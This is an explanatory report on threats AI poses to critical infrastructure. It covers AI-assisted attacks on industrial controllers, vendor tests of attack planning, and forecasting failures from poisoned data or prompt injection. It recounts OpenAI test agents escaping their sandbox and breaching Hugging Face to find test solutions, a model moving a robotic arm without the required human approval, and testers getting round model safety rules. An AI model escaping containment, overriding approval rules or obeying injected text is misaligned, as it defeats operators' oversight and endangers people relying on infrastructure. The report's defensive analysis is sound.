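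Only a single password protected that last server at the utility, and the attacker failed to guess it. Dragos concludes from the case that prevention alone will become less effective and that operators also need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos may well be right, but it sells such monitoring, and prevention worked here.

The case does not show that the attacker needed AI to get as far as he did. Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit, reports that AI tools did most of the technical work in the wider campaign, but that the attacker compromised several organisations by hand. Claude's clearest contribution at the utility was the idea of trying the industrial side at all.

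The strongest official warning in the United States came in August 2026, when CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, DOE and EPA issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It says that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers, which are programmable logic controllers (PLCs) like the one that runs the waterworks' pump. The hackers searched for controllers exposed to the internet and disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They relied on publicly known flaws and on passwords that owners had never changed. The most frequent targets were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

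The agencies called this "an active threat", but they did not report that anyone had shut down a plant. They judged that the hackers were probably exploring targets and practising so that they could cause disruption later. They also said that AI had "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts. They gave no figures for this and no count of the sites affected, so the advisory is better evidence that the threat exists than of how likely an attack is.

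In *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, Starks (2026) reports that Siemens said in response that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities and that the company had not seen more attacks on its industrial products. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, believed it was CISA's first advisory to say that attackers were using AI scripts against OT. He also noticed that the recommended defences were all traditional, including finding every controller, installing updates and taking the controllers off the internet.

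On 30 November 2026, CISA issued a broader alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk reports that CISA had responded to many incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. In CISA's view, the frameworks let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale", reaching more organisations and trying more ways in, without changing their tactics or the vulnerabilities they target.

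The alert matters because it is based on incidents that CISA handled itself and that were no longer confined to one campaign. But CISA did not say how many incidents there were or how many would have happened without AI, and estimating likelihood requires both numbers.

The physical damage attackers did to infrastructure in 2026 makes AI's role harder to judge. By mid-October, attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In a separate campaign that began by March, hackers whom US agencies believe to be linked to Iran connected to exposed American controllers using the manufacturers'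 own software, without needing to exploit any flaw.

People were already doing this damage without AI. Lack of skill never did much to protect controllers that are open to anyone who connects, so AI can do little to make attacking them easier. But these incidents also show how much equipment is within reach. If AI brings in people who didn't know such controllers existed, as it did with the attacker in Monterrey, the number of attacks could rise even if none of them becomes more sophisticated.

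### What security companies have tested

Two American companies published tests on industrial systems in October 2026. The tests fill part of the gap left by AISI, which had only one industrial range, but the companies sell security services and benefit when customers are worried.

Frenos, which tests the defences of industrial systems, ran 16,980 tests on ten AI models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs. For each plan, Frenos told the model about the target, the access already available, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to order the steps, and the researchers checked whether the plan would have worked in a simulation.

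The "90%" in the headlines applies only to the best three models, all commercial, which scored between 89.5% and 92.9%. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that three other frontier models scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. A low score could mean that a model could not plan the attack or that it refused to. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot investigate which explanation is right.

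Frenos acknowledged that its study did not show that AI could find a real plant, break into it and carry out an attack without human direction. The models had no real targets, and they sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that they did not have. The success rates also don't measure how much the plans would help an attacker, since somebody who already knows the target, the way in and the available actions has done much of the work an attack requires.

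Booz Allen, a consultancy and government contractor, had frontier models attack real equipment in an isolated laboratory set up like a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models were told only the network's boundaries, and they met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control area just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it, although the rules required a person to approve any physical action.

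The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. The company's main finding was that the models worked quickly, combining in a single run work that used to take several specialists days. This agrees with what Dragos found in Monterrey. But meeting each objective is weaker evidence than a success rate over repeated attempts, which AISI reports for its ranges.

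Defenders can also use AI to save time. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that Claude made this work much faster. A small waterworks with no security staff would struggle to do the same, and even with the results, someone would still have to fix the controllers.

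### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint public warning. The agencies expected AI models capable of serious cyberattacks to be widely available soon, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." A former intelligence official, discussing the warning in The Cipher Brief, could not recall an earlier joint public warning from the partners. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, directed US agencies to test the cyber abilities of frontier models.

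The partners were concerned about models that let a non-expert coordinate an intrusion that used to require a trained team. Outside experts who had examined the models objected that the threat was not entirely new. The agencies themselves mostly recommended familiar remedies, such as installing updates faster and controlling who can log in. The former official accepted the experts' objection but replied that attacks were now faster, so there could be more of them.

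The two sides disagree less than it may seem. The objection is that the vulnerabilities are the same as before, and the reply is that someone is now more likely to exploit them. CISA's alert five months later supports both. The objection is strongest for an operator that has already taken basic security measures, because a changed password stops fast attackers as well as slow ones. It is weaker for a country with thousands of small utilities, many of which have put off such work for years and could now face attackers able to target all of them.

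Zero Energy has weakened the objection somewhat since June. The models in it found a way through a network that AISI had deliberately secured, so basic security measures might not be enough against the most capable models. In December, NCSC still recommended mostly familiar measures, but it also assumed that some attackers would get in and told organisations to prepare to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

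The partners' timeline of "months" fits AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. It is harder to say whether the prediction has come true, because CISA's incidents prove that attackers have automated tools, but not that those tools match the models the Five Eyes were worried about.

### Threats that bypass infrastructure

A waterworks can partly protect itself against AI-assisted hackers by taking its controllers off the internet. But no infrastructure operator can do anything comparable about AI that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Others, such as the companies that develop the models, are best placed to prevent that harm.

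AISI's evidence on this comes from its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

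To turn a workable plan into a weapon, someone would still have to obtain materials and equipment, carry out the work without being caught and find a way to spread the result. But the findings suggest that the need for expertise protects the public less than it used to, much as with pump controllers. The findings also predate the models released in 2026.

Safeguards in the models are one remaining obstacle. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. They still found a way round the safety rules of every system they tested.

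## Threats from AI built into infrastructure

Infrastructure operators use AI mostly to make predictions and detect anomalies. A power company may use one AI tool to estimate tomorrow's electricity demand and another to find transformers that are running too hot. Some of these uses are old. Crichton and colleagues date the automated scanning of security logs for anomalies to the 1990s. Generative AI, which produces text or code, is newer, and its obvious uses are in office work such as answering customers and writing software.

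### What the adoption figures show

Figures on AI use are easiest to find for energy companies. In L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of surveyed utilities used AI to forecast energy demand, and 53% used it to monitor equipment and predict when it would need repair. Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 American investor-owned utilities in April 2026. Their most mature uses of AI were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. Their use of AI in planning and system design was less mature.

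These companies look well ahead of the rest of the economy in adopting AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of all US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. But the Census figure includes small firms of every kind, and the consultancies' samples may favour companies that are keen on AI. A Berkeley Research Group survey of 100 energy executives, all involved in their companies' AI work, found that 95% had adopted AI to a moderate or large extent, yet only about 40% of the companies used it in core operations, according to ColoradoBiz.

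An installed AI tool may also do very little. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities choosing AI projects, cites industry data in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on AI. A wrong answer from a tool that nobody relies on cannot do much harm, so adoption rates are a poor measure of a sector's exposure.

Figures for other sectors are mostly too broad to show much about infrastructure. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows transportation behind knowledge-based industries in AI use, based on Census data collected between November 2025 and February 2026, but the transportation category includes small haulage firms as well as large carriers. In the EU, 9% of electricity, gas and water suppliers used AI in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence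 in enterprises*. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* gives a later Eurostat figure of 48.72% for information and communication, a group that combines telecoms operators with software companies.

CSET's researchers ran into the same difficulty in their 2024 study. They read what the Treasury and the Department of Energy had written about AI in their sectors under President Biden's order. The Environmental Protection Agency's material on water was dated and short on detail, so they turned to academic reviews. They then held a workshop in June 2024, which Microsoft partly funded, with people from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors.

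Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). They found limited use of older kinds of AI there, partly because operators feared causing errors in critical equipment. Often they could not tell whether a reported use was running, planned or confined to a laboratory. For water, they found no current or near-term examples in their sources, in either office computing or OT. But they also list water facilities among the places where AI detects threats to office systems, so the lack of examples may be due more to limited sources than to an absence of AI.

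### Advice and control

Suppose a waterworks installs an AI tool that monitors the sound of its pumps and warns an engineer when a bearing seems worn. If the warning is wrong, the engineer wastes an hour. A tool that sets the pumps' speed by itself could damage a pump before the engineer notices.

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI tools from active ones. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice, and they want people to approve important actions. They also warn that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, which matters more when the AI helps control it.

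Most AI near physical equipment seems to be passive. The agencies' examples of established and potential uses include models that look for early signs of faults and recommend maintenance, with language models mainly in business systems. But some modern controllers already run small AI models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that the use of AI in power grids is growing rapidly for forecasting and planning, but that security, regulatory and operational risks limit real-time autonomous control.

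A tool meant to give advice can end up in control without any change to its software. This happens when staff approve every recommendation without reading it, or when another program automatically turns the tool's output into instructions, because no person is then making the decision. Asking who could stop a wrong output is therefore more useful than asking what the supplier calls the product.

### From a forecast to a shortage

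A grid operator's AI demand forecaster only gives advice, but its errors can still leave people without power. The figures in the following example are invented.

Engineers train the forecaster on several years of records of the weather, the day of the week and electricity use. Each afternoon, the tool uses the weather forecast to estimate the next evening's peak demand, in this case 10,000 megawatts (MW). Staff use that number to decide which power stations should run. They have to decide a day ahead because some stations take many hours to start.

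The operator also schedules a reserve margin, which is spare capacity in case the forecast is too low or a station breaks down. Here the forecast is 10,000 MW and the reserve is 1,200 MW, so 11,200 MW will be ready. If every station works, the operator runs short only when demand exceeds the forecast by more than 1,200 MW.

The model forecasts demand of 10,000 MW for an ordinary winter evening. Actual demand is 10,400 MW, and the reserve easily covers the difference. Then a cold spell brings −15°C. The coldest evening in the training records was −1°C. Because the model averages similar past evenings, it cannot predict more demand than the highest in those records. It forecasts 10,000 MW again, but demand reaches 11,900 MW.

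The operator is now 700 MW short. It can ask neighbouring grids for power, start any fast gas turbines it has left or pay factories to shut down. If that is not enough, it has to cut off groups of customers in turn, because letting demand exceed supply could bring down the whole grid. At 2 kilowatts per home, 700 MW is the demand of 350,000 homes.

A second forecast can prevent the shortage. Before they had AI, the engineers used a simple formula of 8,100 MW plus 120 MW for every degree below 15°C. For the cold evening, it gives 8,100 + (120 × 30) = 11,700 MW, which is 1,700 MW above the AI's forecast. If staff must investigate whenever the two forecasts differ by more than 500 MW, they will check the weather and schedule for the higher number.

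| Invented figures, in MW | Ordinary evening | Cold spell, AI forecast only | Cold spell, with second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forecast that staff use | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| Reserve margin | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Generation ready | 11,200 | 11,200 | 12,900 |
| Actual demand | 10,400 | 11,900 | 11,900 |
| Result | 800 spare | 700 short | 1,000 spare |

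CISA and its partners recommend this kind of safeguard, with operators setting limits beyond which a process goes back to a method without AI. The old formula was only 200 MW too low on the cold evening, and the reserve would have covered that, so the AI caused the whole shortage in this case.

### How the forecast and the check can fail

Unfamiliar conditions can also develop slowly. Suppose many households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, and each degree of cold now adds 140 MW of demand instead of 120. The difference is 200 MW on a 5°C evening but 600 MW at −15°C. The guidance calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. The second forecast might not reveal the error, because the engineers' formula is out of date as well. Old records are also becoming a less reliable guide for other reasons. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a technical report on the US Department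 of Energy's research site, describes grid planning as moving away from relatively predictable behaviour, partly because of data centres.

An attacker can produce the same kind of error by poisoning the training data. If the records cover 1,000 evenings, she might lower the demand figures for only the ten coldest. Even if this makes the model 1,900 MW too low on those ten evenings, its average error across all 1,000 rises by no more than 19 MW. Staff who judge the model by its average error would probably not notice. If they test it against the altered records, it may even look accurate on the cold evenings. The engineers' formula would reveal the problem, but only if they had set it using records the attacker could not reach.

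Bad records can also be accidental. If a broken meter reports zero all winter, the model can learn the same false pattern, so the agencies ask operators to guard against both accidental and deliberate poisoning.

An attacker may find it easier to falsify the model's inputs than to tamper with the model itself. If an attacker changed the temperature in the incoming weather forecast from −15°C to −1°C, an intact model would predict about 10,000 MW. The engineers' formula would give about the same figure because it uses the same temperature, so comparing the two forecasts would not reveal the attack. To catch it, the operator needs weather data from a separate source, or a member of staff who notices that the forecast is too mild for the conditions outside. The agencies similarly suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

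A language-model assistant gives attackers another way to interfere with the system. Suppose the operator uses one to read maintenance reports and list the power stations that will be available tomorrow. The model receives both its instructions and the reports as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. An attacker who can edit a report could hide an instruction in it to list a closed station as open. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

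If the closed station is a 900 MW plant, the operator will have 10,300 MW on an ordinary evening instead of the 11,200 MW in the plan. Demand of 10,400 MW then leaves it 100 MW short, even though both demand forecasts were good enough. Staff would have to confirm the list with the power stations, because comparing forecasts would not help. The damage could be worse if the assistant were allowed to send instructions to the stations as well as draft a list.

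CISA and its partners consider language models too unreliable to make safety decisions for operational technology, because the models can invent plausible falsehoods even without an attacker. For example, an assistant could list a closed station as open by mistake.

The second forecast is also useful only if staff take its warnings seriously. Suppose the two forecasts differ by more than 500 MW on 40 evenings a year, and the AI is right on 39 of them. After a winter or two, somebody will start approving the AI forecast without looking, including on the evening when it is wrong. For this reason, the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills they need when it fails. An engineer who has not used the old formula for five years may not trust it over a tool that is nearly always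 right.

Some failures stop new forecasts altogether. If the forecaster runs on a supplier's computers, a broken internet connection or a fault at the supplier can make it unavailable when the operator needs it most. This is fairly harmless if the screen goes blank and the engineers turn to their formula, but more dangerous if the software shows yesterday's forecast without warning. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their tools can run on the operator's own premises, or without a continuous connection.

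An operator may depend on such a service without having chosen to. The guidance notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A small utility replacing an old controller may find no alternative without AI, or may not realise that the new controller includes it.

Many operators may use the same model, so one flaw could cause errors at several of them at once. When one grid runs short, it can usually buy power from a neighbour that planned correctly. Suppose each of two grids has a 2% chance of badly underestimating demand on a very cold evening. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of such evenings (0.02 × 0.02), or one in 2,500. If they use the same model and it fails in the same way for both, the figure could approach 2%, or one in 50.

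The real difference would probably be smaller. Neighbours share a cold spell, so their errors were never fully independent, and engineers trained from the same textbooks can also make the same mistake. But a shared model can make things worse when a supplier sends a faulty update to all its customers on the same day. A second forecast helps only if it comes from a different method or supplier. The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice, which would warn other operators after one operator has a problem.

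### What the joint guidance asks of operators

CISA published the guidance with Australia's cyber agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and sets out four principles.

| Principle | What the agencies ask of an operator |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI can fail, agree with suppliers who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its outputs and work without it |
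| Consider AI use in OT | Ask whether an established technology would do the job, protect operational data, and find out what AI is inside suppliers' products |
| Establish governance and assurance | Decide who is accountable, include AI in existing security audits, and test it away from live equipment first |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | List and monitor every AI component, keep people involved in decisions, and plan how to bypass or replace AI that fails |

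The second principle could prevent the most trouble, because an operator that decides a simple formula is good enough avoids all the problems above. Idaho National Laboratory similarly recommends that utilities identify a gap in their business before looking for an AI tool to fill it.

As an example of such a decision, the agencies describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut generator downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it insists that false alarms be rare. The only risk they list is that the AI could lead the company to replace equipment too early. Missing a failing generator seems more dangerous, because if the company has cut back on routine inspections, staff may not catch the problem either.

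The advice on data is more concrete. The agencies prefer that the OT network push out the readings an AI tool needs, without giving the tool a permanent connection back in. The demand forecaster would receive meter readings this way, so an intruder who took it over could falsify the forecast but could not use the forecaster to reach the equipment.

The guidance is voluntary. It lists AI risks, their effects and possible remedies, but doesn't estimate how likely each risk is, so it offers little help to an operator who can afford only some of the remedies. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, not operational technology.

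Difficulties reported to Crichton and colleagues in 2024 suggest that many utilities would struggle to follow the advice. Small providers often lack AI staff, and some run equipment so old that it produces no usable digital data. Responsibility for AI within companies was so unclear that one participant called it a "hot potato" passed between executives.

Infrastructure companies are also used to rules that they either meet or break, and such rules do not suit tools with probabilistic results. No tool could meet a rule that its electricity forecasts be accurate every evening. A workable rule might require the forecast to be within 500 MW on 99% of evenings, but somebody would then have to plan for the other three or four evenings a year.

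### Outages and their causes

It is hard to establish how often deployed AI has already caused an outage or accident in power, water, rail, aviation or telecommunications. The failures described above are plausible, and some follow directly from how the tools work, but that does not show how often they happen. Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that operators should share information about AI failures, but disagreed about whether to use formal reporting or informal collections such as the AI Incident Database.

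An AI failure may also be recorded under another cause. If the grid operator cuts off 350,000 homes during a cold spell, the cold is the obvious explanation. To count the event as an AI failure, investigators would need to show that the forecast was wrong, that staff acted on it, and that the homes would have kept power with the older method. This requires a record of the tool's inputs and outputs, which is one reason the agencies ask operators to keep logs.

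The opposite error is to blame AI for an outage it did not cause. On Friday 13 November 2026, communications and radar data became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct American aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 that evening, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights.

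The trouble that led to the FAA's nationwide ground stop started while a contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, according to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*. The installation was part of a project to replace copper lines with optical fibre. The article says people quickly began to suspect the FAA's new AI tools for air traffic control. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, would not rule out a cyberattack.

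Four days later, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, called the speculation about AI unfounded. On the same day, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said investigators had recreated the event but still did not know its root cause, as Cyprus Mail's *Root cause of US aviation shutdown not yet determined, Duffy says* (2026) reports. The FAA had tested this type of router for a year and had installed 68 others without trouble.

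Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, based on a preliminary analysis. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports his testimony that a technician had tried and failed to install the router in October. When the technician returned in November, he did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

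Duffy told the Senate the next day that a router configuration error and poor network monitoring had contributed to the shutdown, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris instead blamed two incompatible types of router, and said the change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's manufacturer said its device had worked as the installer configured it.

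Each of them has a reason to prefer its own version, and the explanation of the exact cause may change as the investigation continues. But none of the accounts involves AI, so the event does not belong in a count of AI failures. The FAA uses AI elsewhere in air traffic control, but that does not change the result under the removal test, because the router would still have flooded the network without those tools.

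When there are few cases, a single wrong entry can greatly change an assessor's estimates. If, for example, an assessor had recorded three genuine AI outages over ten years, adding the ground stop would raise the estimated rate by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4 a year. The estimated damage could rise much more, because few outages ground a whole country's aircraft. The assessor might then tell the FAA to spend money on checking its AI when it needed to supervise contractors and their routers better.

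A router should also have been the first suspected cause, because one had caused delays before. In 2009, a technician from Harris, the company that later became L3Harris, set up a router incorrectly while installing fibre lines for the FAA, and WPXI's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* reports that the mistake delayed 820 flights. Yet Duffy said in CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network"* that technicians had done such work thousands of times and "this has never happened".

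## Cases that belong to both kinds

Once investigators traced the November ground stop to a router, the FAA's AI tools were no longer a plausible cause. Other cases remain hard to classify even when everyone agrees on what happened, because the danger depends on both what the AI can do and where it is deployed.

### Agents that broke in without an attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

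OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it kept the agents in a "sandbox", an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from 8 July the agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into parts of the company's live infrastructure, and they downloaded four private collections of code.

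OpenAI describes all this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Under the removal test, this was a capability threat, because the exposed credentials and software flaws would still have let the agents in even if Hugging Face had stopped using AI to run its own systems. The same could happen to a hospital or a water company if agents inferred that it held a file they needed.

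The closest of CISA's categories for the Hugging Face breach is "failures in AI design and implementation", because nobody was using the agents to attack. But that category doesn't reflect how much the breach resembled an attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had to find the intruder and shut it out, as it would with a criminal.

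An assessor who starts from a list of hostile actors could miss the case. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses a common definition of a threat, which requires an actor with both the intent and the capability to do harm. The agents were not a threat under that definition because nobody intended harm, but GAO's broader definition covers them.

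The agents' capability explains only part of what happened. On 8 May, an agent whose task required files from the internet tried to get out of its environment and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using notes that agents had left for one another on the software service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed it, and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

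A weaker model would probably not have found previously unknown flaws, and better containment might have kept a strong model from using them. Neither test covers containment, because OpenAI is not an infrastructure operator in the usual sense. If AI stopped improving but more companies ran agents like these with their safeguards off, break-ins could still become more common, even if infrastructure operators installed no AI. This case is better described as a capability threat that begins as an accident, and its likelihood depends heavily on how well the developer contains and monitors its models.

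### A frontier model in the control room

After a storm, the staff of a grid control room may face hundreds of alarms at once. A frontier model could read them all, work out which faults matter and recommend which switches to open or close. This use is still mostly in the future, as CSET found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology in 2024. But ARI cites a Department of Energy report from that year that lists grid operations among the possible uses of generative AI. The department's researchers warned that such models can give varying outputs unless engineers prevent it.

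The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 puts such a model on the integration side. It treats the model as something the operator has chosen to install and must supervise, limit and be able to bypass. The removal test gives the same result, because the model's mistakes cannot harm a control room that doesn't have it.

This placement leaves out most of what happens when the model improves. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier could replace it with a better version overnight, changing the operator's risk without the operator installing anything. The invented figures below show how the risk might change over 1,000 recommendations.

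| | Older model | Better model, same job | Better model, bigger job | Better model, bigger job, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 95% | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Homes cut off per error | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected total of homes cut off | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |

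If nothing else changes, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes causes a tenth of the harm. But the operator may let the model plan for a whole region instead of one substation because of the improvement, so that each error affects 20 times as many homes. The expected harm is then twice what it was with the older model, even if staff check just as carefully. If they also check less because the model is nearly always right, more errors get through than before. The table leaves out the benefits, which could be large if the model restores power faster after storms.

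ARI cites a 2012 review of 74 studies, from fields including health care and aviation, which found that human oversight gets worse when an automated system offers an answer. The studies predate today's language models, but they concern human behaviour, which has probably changed less than the technology.

Organisations are also giving AI bigger jobs. According to ARI, the US armed forces already rely on AI for maintenance and logistics and increasingly use it for planning and operations. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. A utility has less reason to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, because it isn't competing with an enemy when it schedules power stations.

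A more capable model may also fail by trying to get past barriers that would stop a simple program. OpenAI's agents attacked a service when they could not get the files their tasks required. A control room contains many deliberate barriers, such as an interlock that stops anyone from switching on a line while crews are repairing it, and a model that is good at getting past obstacles might look for a way round them. OpenAI notes that the models in the July incident lacked the safeguards of its commercial products, so the incident is weak evidence about how a product would behave in a control room. It is still a good reason to test for such behaviour before connecting a model to switches.

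The freeze test holds capability constant, so it misses how integration threats change as AI improves. An assessor can see the effect by reversing the test and imagining that operators install no more AI while the AI they already have keeps improving. A model in a control room is an integration threat, but the size of the threat depends on the model's capability and on how much authority the operator gives it as it improves.

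### AI used for defence

A waterworks might install an AI tool to monitor its network for intruders. CISA's risk categories cover both an attacker fooling the tool and poor design making it miss an intruder. They don't cover the tool's benefits, such as the attacks it stops, which CISA addresses separately in its AI roadmap.

The removal test has two simple outcomes, and this case fits neither. If the waterworks removes its AI tool, nobody can fool the tool any more, but the waterworks becomes less likely to notice criminals who use AI of their own. An assessor therefore has to apply the test to each threat separately and then compare the two, which requires figures for the net effect of defensive AI.

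The added weakness can be serious. ARI reports that in July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The assistant had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error in the instructions kept them from running. Security tools also reach their users through supplier updates, and they often need wide access to a network.

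Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, thinks going without tools like Anthropic's Mythos is the greater danger. In June 2026 remarks carried by EIN Presswire, he described a demonstration in which Anthropic's staff told the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty its accounts. Mythos did so, and could then repair the flaw. Garbarino concluded that defenders could not keep working "at human speed" against attackers working at computer speed.

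His argument connects the two kinds of threat, because attackers' use of AI gives operators a reason to install their own. The freeze test separates installation from capability, but in practice the two may increase together. ARI cites a survey in which the share of chief operating officers whose companies had adopted AI-powered cybersecurity management rose from 17% to 55% between May 2023 and August 2024. The survey does not show how many of those companies were responding to attackers' use of AI.

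Acting quickly can also do harm. A tool that disconnects a suspicious pump controller within two seconds could stop an intruder whom the engineer would not have noticed until the next morning, but after a false alarm it would disconnect a pump that was working properly. Requiring human approval, as CISA and its partners recommend, would slow the tool down. A waterworks could let the tool act by itself on the office network, where a mistaken disconnection does little harm, and have it only warn staff about problems with the pumps.

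Garbarino also pointed out that many water and power systems were not designed to be digital, and that some of their flaws may be impossible to fix. AI that finds an unfixable flaw helps attackers more than defenders, unless the operator can isolate the equipment.

### AI companies and data centres as infrastructure

In its August 2026 report, ARI proposed that the president make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector. The sector would consist of organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It would include the companies that build frontier models, their data centres, the makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

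ARI bases its case on four conditions that CISA has proposed for judging new sectors:

- The sector's assets provide a common function.
- Losing them would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules do not manage the risks adequately.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI is concerned mainly because a few companies build the models that many other organisations depend on, so one compromised model could spread weaknesses across several sectors. Attackers could also steal a model or poison its training data. The companies have good commercial reasons to protect themselves, but ARI argues that they cannot coordinate protection across sectors or hold off hostile states alone. ARI also cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

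Designation would give the sector a lead agency, security standards, intelligence estimates of the risks it faces and a duty to report serious cyber incidents. The report asks for a lead agency specific to AI. One of its authors, Jessica Maksimov, said CISA made the most sense because it already coordinates across departments, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had proposed in June that only AI data centres become the 17th sector, also under CISA.

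Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expect the government to eventually treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, but see problems with creating a new sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, said that existing sectors such as information technology could cover frontier models. Under ANCHOR-CI, the system of councils set up in July, CISA's director can add individual companies to those sectors. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, considered CISA well placed but warned against copying the existing arrangements, because the 16 sectors "are all over the place" in how they work.

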